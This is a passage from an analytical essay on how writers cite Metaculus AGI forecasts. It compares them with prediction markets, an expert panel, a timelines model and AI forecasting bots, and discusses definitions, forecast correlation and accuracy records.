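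Academic papers also vary in how they cite Metaculus. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) gives the full title of the general AI question and notes that the median of 2032 was only the forecast at the time of publication, but it lists Metaculus in a table of "expert opinions". In a footnote, *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) describes a Metaculus question on the "conditional date" of AGI as a survey. Because that question is conditional, its forecast may differ from those on the two main questions.

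PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, uses the easier question. Its *Timelines to AGI* lists Metaculus first among a few forecasts, with a 50% chance of "weak AGI" by 2027. PauseAI doesn't define the term there or say when it checked the forecast. Its argument hardly depends on the date, though. Because human extinction is at stake, the group recommends acting as if AGI could arrive within months.

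Clear examples of official reports citing Metaculus numbers are hard to find. The closest seems to be *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published in 2026 by RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that often works for the US government. RAND chose the subject itself but addressed several of its recommendations to American policymakers.

Governments may also have less use for a single date. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, written for British policymakers, describes several possible futures built from six major uncertainties. Officials can use them to plan without first agreeing on when AGI is most likely to arrive.

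When politicians do give dates, the source can be impossible to trace. In the House of Lords on 3 February 2026, Lord Ranger of Northwood said that most experts expected AGI "between 2040 and 2045, if at all" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He gave no source that listeners could check, as they could have checked a Metaculus date. The Metaculus median a few days earlier was November 2033, so he was probably relying on something else, perhaps a survey of AI researchers.

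### Why writers choose Metaculus

Metaculus is free and takes a minute to check. Alexander points out that the other way to get forecasts of top human quality was to hire a team of superforecasters, which took weeks and cost thousands of dollars.

The forecasts are also more current than most publications, because Metaculus forecasters can respond to news the same day. According to RAND, the first *International AI Safety Report*, from January 2025, needed two updates that autumn because AI was advancing too fast for a yearly schedule.

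Metaculus shows the median date followed by the quartiles in brackets, so writers can easily cite the date alone and omit the quartiles. The site has a page of resources for journalists and an API for downloading its data. Anyone can also embed a live forecast in a web page, which would keep an article's figure up to date.

Finally, each question has a public history. A survey repeated every year or two produces a few points, but Metaculus can plot a continuous line. When the forecast date moves decades earlier, the graph is striking, and readers can understand it without knowing about scoring rules or resolution criteria.

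### From the question page to a headline

An article can leave out parts of the forecast it cites, as The Decoder's did. In 2023 the Metaculus crowd gave an even chance that the first weakly general AI system would arrive by January 2026. The article's opening sentence presented this as a prediction of "a weak human-like AI in January 2026", and the headline left out "weak".

| On the question page | In the headline |
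|---|---|
| The easier of two AGI questions | "Human-like AI" |
| Four tests that one system must pass | Nothing |
| A 50% chance by January 2026 | "Predicts" AI "by 2026" |
| Lower and upper quartiles | Nothing |
| A forecast that changes from day to day | No date for the forecast |

The choice of question matters most here. The same article gave a median of October 2031 for the harder question, which fits the words "human-like" at least as well. A headline writer could have cited the same website for that date, which is nearly six years later.

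The quartiles from 2023 don't seem to be available anymore, but around New Year 2025 the quartiles for weakly general AI were four years apart. Readers of the headline couldn't have known the crowd was so unsure. Anyone who remembers only the headline will also think the forecast simply failed when 2026 began.

The article itself included more, such as the growth in the number of forecasters and two of the four tests, but it changed the criteria. It described weakly general AI as able to do all the tasks that a typical college graduate can easily do. The actual criteria are four tests that such a graduate could easily pass, which is far less demanding. The article also replaced the model car in the harder question with "a car".

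The headline could have been "Forecasters give AI an even chance of passing four tests by January 2026", which is only five words longer than the real one, though it would probably have attracted fewer readers.

The table compares how other writers identified the forecast in their text.

| Source | Question | Date of forecast | Anything besides the median? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roser | General | November 2022 | No |
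| *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* | General | Time of publication | No |
| *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* | Both | July 2025 | No |
| PauseAI | Weakly general | Not given | No |
| 80,000 Hours | General | February 2026 | 25% date |

Most of these writers made clear which question they meant, and most gave some date for the forecast. Hadshar did both, labelling a 2028 median as the forecast for "weak AGI" as of 31 October 2022. Writers most often leave out the range, though it takes only a few words to include.

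### What Epoch AI's weight of 0.23 meant

In a 2023 review of AI timelines, Epoch AI gave Metaculus a weight of 0.23. People have since cited this weight as a reason to take Metaculus's AI forecasts seriously, but it is easy to misread as a 23% chance that Metaculus was right.

Epoch AI separated forecasts based on explicit models from those based on judgment. For each of the five judgment-based forecasts, it asked eight of its staff how likely the source was to be well calibrated on this problem. It then scaled each person's answers to add up to 1 and averaged them across the eight.

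| Judgment-based forecast | Median | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey of researchers | 2059 | 0.08 |

Metaculus's weight was only slightly above 0.20, the share each of the five sources would get if they were weighted equally. The scaling also removes any information about absolute trust. Someone who thought each source had a 90% chance of being well calibrated would give each a weight of 0.20, as would someone who thought each had a 5% chance. Epoch AI cautioned against reading the weights too literally and described them as rough measures of relative trustworthiness.

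The staff's weights for Metaculus ranged from 0.14 to 0.40, and four of the eight gave it less than an equal share. Only one trusted it more than Samotsvety. Epoch AI attributed the high weights for Metaculus and Samotsvety partly to its staff's familiarity with both. Besiroglu had led Metaculus before co-founding Epoch AI. Epoch AI also acknowledged that it was unclear how accurate Metaculus users were on long-term AI questions.

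The Metaculus forecast was taken from the general AI question on 11 October 2022, when 314 people had answered. Epoch AI combined the five forecasts by taking a weighted average of the logarithms of their odds, using the weights in the table. This gave a 57% chance of AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2050. Leaving Metaculus out and scaling up the other weights lowers that figure only to about 55%, because Samotsvety and Cotra gave similar probabilities.

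The choice between judgments and models mattered much more. The combined median was 2045 for the judgments and 2089 for the models, and Epoch AI didn't merge the two. If each group got half the weight, Metaculus would get less than an eighth of the total.

### Fifty years to five

The 80,000 Hours review of AGI forecasts, first published in March 2025, opens with a graph of the Metaculus forecast. According to the caption, over four years the "mean estimate" fell from 50 years away to five. The caption mentions problems with the definition but presents the graph as part of a broader pattern of falling estimates.

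Further down, the author, Benjamin Todd, explains that the definition includes robotics but leaves out long projects and original scientific ideas, and that the forecasters seem unusually interested in AI. He gives some weight to each of five groups of forecasters but prefers to form his own view by looking at what causes AI progress, so his argument doesn't depend on the graph.

Readers can reasonably trust the line's direction more than its latest value. A definition that is too easy should make the dates too early throughout, so the fall in the line will still be informative. The direction is less reliable if the question's wording or the group of forecasters changes along the way, and both changed on the general AI question.

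The graph's scale also makes the fall look slightly larger, because it shows years remaining, which shrink by one every year even if the forecast date never changes. If a forecast moves from 2070 to 2030 over five years, the date has moved 40 years but the time remaining has fallen by 45.

The page also shows how a number can stay in use after it goes out of date. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours updated the text to give a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Both dates were two years later than a year before. The caption still has "five years", and the summary table still has a 25% chance by 2027, though the table labels this as a January 2025 figure.

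RAND's review cites 80,000 Hours and gives both versions of the fall in the Metaculus median. In the main text, the median falls from about 2070 to about 2033. In a footnote, it falls "from 50 years to five years from 2025" for both "weak" and "strong" AGI. The footnote can't be right for the weakly general question, whose median was about 30 years away in early 2020 and about two years away at the start of 2025.

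RAND disclosed that language models had drafted most of the text. Its staff checked the drafts and corrected errors such as outdated information and conflated concepts. The footnote may be an error they missed.

Longterm Wiki, which is also largely machine-written, has similar problems. A copy from April 2026 still gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031, the figures that 80,000 Hours had replaced two months earlier. Elsewhere the site gives November 2027 as the Metaculus median for AGI, based on more than 1,700 forecasters. The date and the number of forecasters suggest that this is the weakly general question, but the entry doesn't identify it. The site therefore has two Metaculus dates for "AGI", more than three years apart, and doesn't explain the difference.

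### A lower bar

RAND mainly warns that Metaculus's criteria for AGI are easier to meet than many common definitions. RAND itself mostly uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It argues that forecasting sites need criteria they can check, which narrows the target, and that narrower targets are easier to reach. Metaculus dates would then be earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

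That is a good reason not to compare the dates directly, although the Atari game shows that a narrow target can also be harder to reach. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. If wording can move one group's median by 69 years, definitions alone could explain the 14-year gap between the researchers' 2047 and Metaculus's 2033.

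RAND also warns that long-running questions tie up traders' money and that rich traders can distort prices. These two warnings apply to the prediction markets that RAND discusses alongside Metaculus, but not to Metaculus itself.

RAND rates the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates as a highly robust signal and any specific date as a weak one. This is a more cautious use of Metaculus than quoting the latest median. But the direction depends on the period, since the median forecast for general AI moved later during most of 2025.

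### Do the sources repeat one another?

RAND treats surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as independent methods, and argues that their agreement about the direction strengthens the evidence. It acknowledges that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and can therefore make the same mistakes. As further support, RAND cites a European assessment that it calls "independent", though the reference list shows that RAND published it too. That assessment reviewed the same evidence and found AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040 or earlier.

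Many of the forecasts are directly linked. In a copy of the Metaculus page for the weakly general question, the background text summarises two surveys of AI researchers above the resolution criteria, so anyone reading from the top sees other people's dates first. Epoch AI describes Samotsvety's members as selected partly for their performance on Metaculus, and the team adapted its definition of AGI from a Metaculus question. Some of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament discussed the Metaculus median before giving their own dates. 80,000 Hours lists Metaculus, Samotsvety and those superforecasters separately, but the three groups had some contact with one another's work.

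Readers of Epoch AI's review noticed the same problem. One commenter on the LessWrong version thought that Metaculus and Samotsvety already took the other forecasts into account, especially Cotra's model, and complained of a "severe echo chamber effect". The commenter therefore gave more weight to models based only on broad historical patterns, such as one with a median after 2100. A commenter on the EA Forum version wished it were easier to tell how independent the forecasts were, though neither commenter had measured how much they overlapped.

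If n sources are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent sources:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Five sources with a correlation of 0.2 carry as much information as 2.8 independent sources. With a correlation of 0.6, they carry as much as 1.5, so the four sources after the first together add half as much information as one independent source would. Nobody knows the correlation for AGI forecasts, because no AGI question has resolved.

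The different groups in Todd's comparison of short-term forecasts mostly erred in the same direction, by expecting too little progress. Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. The groups could have made similar mistakes without copying one another, since the same events may have surprised them all.

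The five medians in Epoch AI's table span 21 years, which suggests that the forecasters were not mostly repeating one another. Karnofsky and Cotra worked at the same foundation and discussed AI timelines with each other, yet their medians are 20 years apart. Part of that gap may be because he made his forecast about a year before she made hers.

The Metaculus crowd also doesn't simply follow prominent articles. In February 2025, its median forecast for general AI was April 2030. *AI 2027* appeared that April, and by July the median had moved to 2033, further from the scenario's early date. The median might have moved even later without *AI 2027*.

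Metaculus stores the time of every forecast, so it or other researchers could check whether forecasts move towards the dates in popular articles on days without other AI news. No such study seems to exist.

Citations could also affect when AGI arrives. RAND argues that forecasts of early arrival attract money and talent, which can speed up development, while forecasts of late arrival may slow it down. Its example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. The chip industry adopted this trend as a target, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A Metaculus date could work similarly if investors planned around it, or have the opposite effect if governments restricted AI in response. There is no good evidence that a Metaculus forecast has done either.

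## Markets, expert panels and AI forecasters as alternatives

Readers who doubt the Metaculus date for AGI can compare it with market prices, a regular survey of experts, a published mathematical model or the forecasts of AI systems. Accuracy alone would not make any of these as central as Metaculus, because Metaculus has hundreds of AI questions and anyone can take part or look up a forecast. Both of its AGI questions have also been open since 2020, and writers already know where to find the date.

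### Market prices for AGI

Traders on Manifold bet with play money, while those on Kalshi and Polymarket use real money. The table gives some of their AGI forecasts.

| Market | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 |
| Kalshi, any company | A company explicitly announces that it has achieved AGI | 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030, 73% before 2031 |
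| Manifold | AGI arrives | Even odds of before or after 2036 |

The Kalshi prices come from *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* and *When will any company achieve AGI?*, two undated listings on the website of Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet. The Manifold figure is older. The Information reported it, apparently in late 2025, when Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year.

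Kalshi's rules are easy to apply because nobody has to test an AI system. The broader market excludes announcements of "near-AGI" or "AGI-level" systems. But a company could build AGI and avoid the word for legal reasons, or announce AGI for the publicity. The chance of a publicity announcement may be why the price for an announcement before 2030 is so high, while Metaculus's mid-2026 forecast implied only about a 42% chance that a system would meet the general AI criteria by then.

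Markets are also harder to follow over time. Each Kalshi contract has a deadline, so Kalshi has no single series of AGI dates to compare from year to year. Manifold lets anyone open a market with their own definition, which gives it wide coverage, but readers have to work out which market to trust.

### Why distant prices are weak

Money in a bet on 2031 can't earn interest elsewhere. Suppose savings earn 4% a year and a winning share pays $1 in five years. That dollar is worth about 82 cents today, so a trader who believes the event has probability p values a Yes share at $0.82 × p and a No share at $0.82 × (1 − p).

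If both shares cost 50 cents, buying Yes makes sense only for someone who puts the chance above 61%, and buying No only for someone who puts it below 39%. Everyone in between would do better to keep their money in the bank. A price of 50% could therefore last for years even if most well-informed people thought the chance was 40%.

Market prices for unlikely events can stay too high when a question takes years to resolve. If Yes costs 5 cents, No costs about 95, so a trader who is certain that the event won't happen would make 5 cents on 95 over five years, or about 1% a year. If savings earn 4%, that trader would make more from savings than from buying No at any Yes price below about 18 cents.

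Locking up money in a long bet is less of a problem if the exchange pays interest on it. Traders can also sell early, but that helps only if other people come round to their view first. The best traders have another reason to avoid a bet that runs until 2031, because they can use the same money for many short bets. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) includes a start-up founder's report that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months.

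Much of the interest in AI markets is short-term. According to The Information, bets on OpenAI's latest model came to nearly $10 million in a week. Prices for later years in Kalshi's any-company market look odd, rising by seven percentage points for 2029 but only two for 2030. This is more likely because few traders have tried to correct the price than because they have a reason for thinking 2030 so unlikely.

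Manifold avoids part of this problem because play money earns no interest in a bank. But its traders still can't use the same play money for another bet, and they lose nothing of real value if they are wrong.

### An expert panel's date of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. It also surveys the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a survey held between 20 April and 11 May.

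The institute asked for the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, when. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

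The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

These dates are not directly comparable with the Metaculus median, which includes the chance that AGI never arrives. If experts give AGI only an 80% chance before 2100, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. That happens around 2057, about halfway between 2050 and 2065. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from different answers, but it suggests that the like-for-like gap from Metaculus's mid-2026 date of November 2030 was nearly 27 years rather than 19.

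### How much of the gap is the definition?

LEAP's definition is demanding because the date depends on the last occupation that AI matches. A system that outperformed top lawyers, programmers and accountants would still fail if it couldn't match a good film editor. The system must also be affordable and on sale, and the panel must agree that it qualifies. On Metaculus, a single successful demonstration of each test could be enough. LEAP's definition is easier in one respect, because it leaves out physical work, while Metaculus requires a system to assemble a model Ferrari.

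In a footnote, the institute also describes the event as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This description sets a higher standard of performance, but it doesn't cover all occupations or mention cost.

The panel's forecasts about software suggest that the definition matters a lot. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures how long tasks take human experts and how often AI can complete them. The median expert expected AI to succeed on 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. They therefore expect AI to do a day's programming about two decades before it can outperform professionals in every office job. Someone with those views could easily expect a system to pass Metaculus's four tests around 2030.

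The gap could also come from differences between the groups of forecasters. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a date about 20 years later than Metaculus's, using much the same tests. The difference in definition probably accounts for a large part of today's gap, but the number of years can't be determined from the available forecasts. LEAP could find out by asking its panel Metaculus's question.

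One advantage of LEAP is that it can survey the same people repeatedly. In summer 2025 it first asked about AI's likely impact by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, and it repeated the question in spring 2026. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. New participants can't explain those increases, whereas they may explain much of a change on Metaculus. But this was the first question LEAP had repeated, so its AGI date has no earlier value for comparison. People also can't join the expert panel just by opening an account, as they can on Metaculus.

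### How the panel has done so far

In the comparison described earlier, Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, found that experts had underestimated AI progress less than superforecasters had. Todd forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, by the end of 2026. This was well above the average forecast of every group in the survey, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most forecasters expected AI to reach a METR time horizon of three hours, at 80% success, by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

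The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Todd attributes many of his early errors to uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster progress continued. He also misread low benchmark scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is the same step as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can climb quickly. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

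These results are a reason to suspect that LEAP's forecast of 2050 is too late, but they don't show by how much. Several of the misses reflect the same surge in AI abilities, and other forecasters may have corrected their mistakes as Todd did. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Someone could have underestimated AI's test scores and still be right that AI will take decades to master every occupation.

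### A model with visible assumptions

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes a model whose inputs anyone can change, so readers can see which assumptions produce its dates. They can't see this from a Metaculus or LEAP date alone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses the model to forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

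A simple version of the model needs three numbers:

- u, how many times faster AI makes software engineers today
- d, the time in which u − 1 doubles
- U, the speed-up at which AI counts as an Automated Coder

If the doubling time stays constant, the wait is

d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a final speed-up of 20. The formula then gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028.

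Estimates of today's speed-up vary widely. A METR study found that AI made engineers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In an internal survey, Anthropic's staff said on average that AI made them 4 times as fast, but employees of an AI company may overestimate how much its product helps them. The table shows how the date changes with the speed-up if Kokotajlo's other two estimates stay the same.

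| Speed-up today | Basis | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's study | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of METR's study | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | September 2027 |

The doubling time matters about as much. If the speed-up is 2 today, a doubling time of ten months instead of five would delay the Automated Coder until early 2030. A reader who disagrees with the result can therefore trace it to a specific assumption, which is impossible with a Metaculus median.

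Even so, people who share a model can reach very different conclusions. In the full version, Kokotajlo's median is November 2027, Halstead's is January 2029 and Lifland's is January 2030. Kokotajlo gives a 90% chance of arrival by April 2030, while Lifland doesn't reach 90% until October 2070. All three forecasts are conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, so regulation or a voluntary slowdown would push the dates back. An Automated Coder isn't AGI, since it could replace programmers without being able to do most other jobs. The model is most useful for showing what would have to be true for AI to automate its own development soon.

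### AI systems that forecast

Since 2024 Metaculus has held tournaments for bots that use language models to research questions and enter forecasts. *FutureEval* (Metaculus, 2026) describes the programme that now includes these tournaments. Metaculus also runs the main AI models with a fixed prompt on most of its open questions, and ranks the models as the questions resolve.

In each tournament with a human benchmark, ten Pro Forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots, which can't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on the other questions, combines their forecasts, and scores the result against the Pros' combined forecast. A score of zero means the bots and the Pros did equally well. On yes-or-no questions, −20 means the Pros typically gave what happened a probability about 22% higher than the bots did, such as 61% where the bots gave 50%.

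| Tournament | Questions for bots | Also answered by Pros | Bot team's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 424 | 100 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 348 | 96 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 297 | 99 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | | | −0.26 |

The question counts for 2025 come from Wilson and Bash and from Metaculus. The Pros' lead over the bots in both 2025 tournaments was too large to attribute to luck. In September, Wilson (2026) reported in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* that the lead had since almost disappeared. Wilson found that the gap in the summer tournament was so small that, if the teams were equally good, luck would produce one at least as large about 94% of the time.

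In Metaculus's analysis of the spring tournament, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between bots and Pros ran from −4.87 to +2.37, so the Pros could still have had a modest real advantage. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. Nine Pros beat every bot in the spring. In the summer only four of the ten Pros did, though the best individual forecasters were still human.

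Adding more bots made the combined forecast worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of ten. Among human forecasters, by contrast, removing those with the lowest reputations made the Community Prediction slightly less accurate.

Comparisons with ordinary Metaculus users show similar progress. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that the best models fell short of the site's top forecasters but might match its average user. That summer, one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th of 551 in the Metaculus Cup, the site's seasonal contest. That rank overstates the bot's skill because people who skip questions earn fewer points. Metaculus also ranked it 37th among the 51 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. By May 2026, bots were close to the Community Prediction in accuracy.

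Specialised systems have since done better. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the AI forecasting company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Cup, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the unfinished summer Cup on 20 August. De Neufville works with Preseen, but he cautions that these contests are more like exhibition matches than strict tests.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* made a stronger claim in July 2026, reporting that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on a separate benchmark. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the AI systems kept improving while the human benchmark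 stayed the same.

Some of ForecastBench's questions come from Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket, and the AI systems are given the current human forecast or price. Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 entries had done worse on these questions than they would have by copying that number, and that none had clearly done better after adjusting for the number of entries. A system that matches superforecasters on such questions may therefore only be good at judging when to leave the crowd's forecast unchanged, and it would lose that help if people stopped forecasting.

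### Bots and the AGI dates

Metaculus leaves bots out of the Community Prediction by default, so they shouldn't contribute directly to its published AGI dates. But AI probably has some indirect influence on those dates. De Neufville says that top forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis. Metaculus cites a study of 991 people in which access to an assistant based on GPT-4-Turbo made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. Metaculus doesn't know how many of its AGI forecasters consulted a language model before choosing a date.

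AI systems could forecast when AGI will arrive on request, for any definition and as often as someone wanted, which would give them better coverage than any human venue. But most of their record comes from questions that resolve within a few months, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Like the human crowd's record, it is therefore weak evidence of how accurate their AGI forecasts would be.

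AI forecasters also seem to share humans' difficulty in predicting AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI seems to have done so in September. One possible reason is that forecasters give extra weight to things staying as they are, which usually helps but would make them too slow when AI is changing quickly. The prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes a reminder that good forecasters do this. According to Metaculus, the Pros gave a 78% chance that Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl, while the bots gave 20%. The bots had put more weight on the status quo, and Musk didn't attend.

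For now, other organisations are publishing forecasts by AI systems alongside Metaculus's, not in place of them. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI systems, and includes the AI systems' reasoning.
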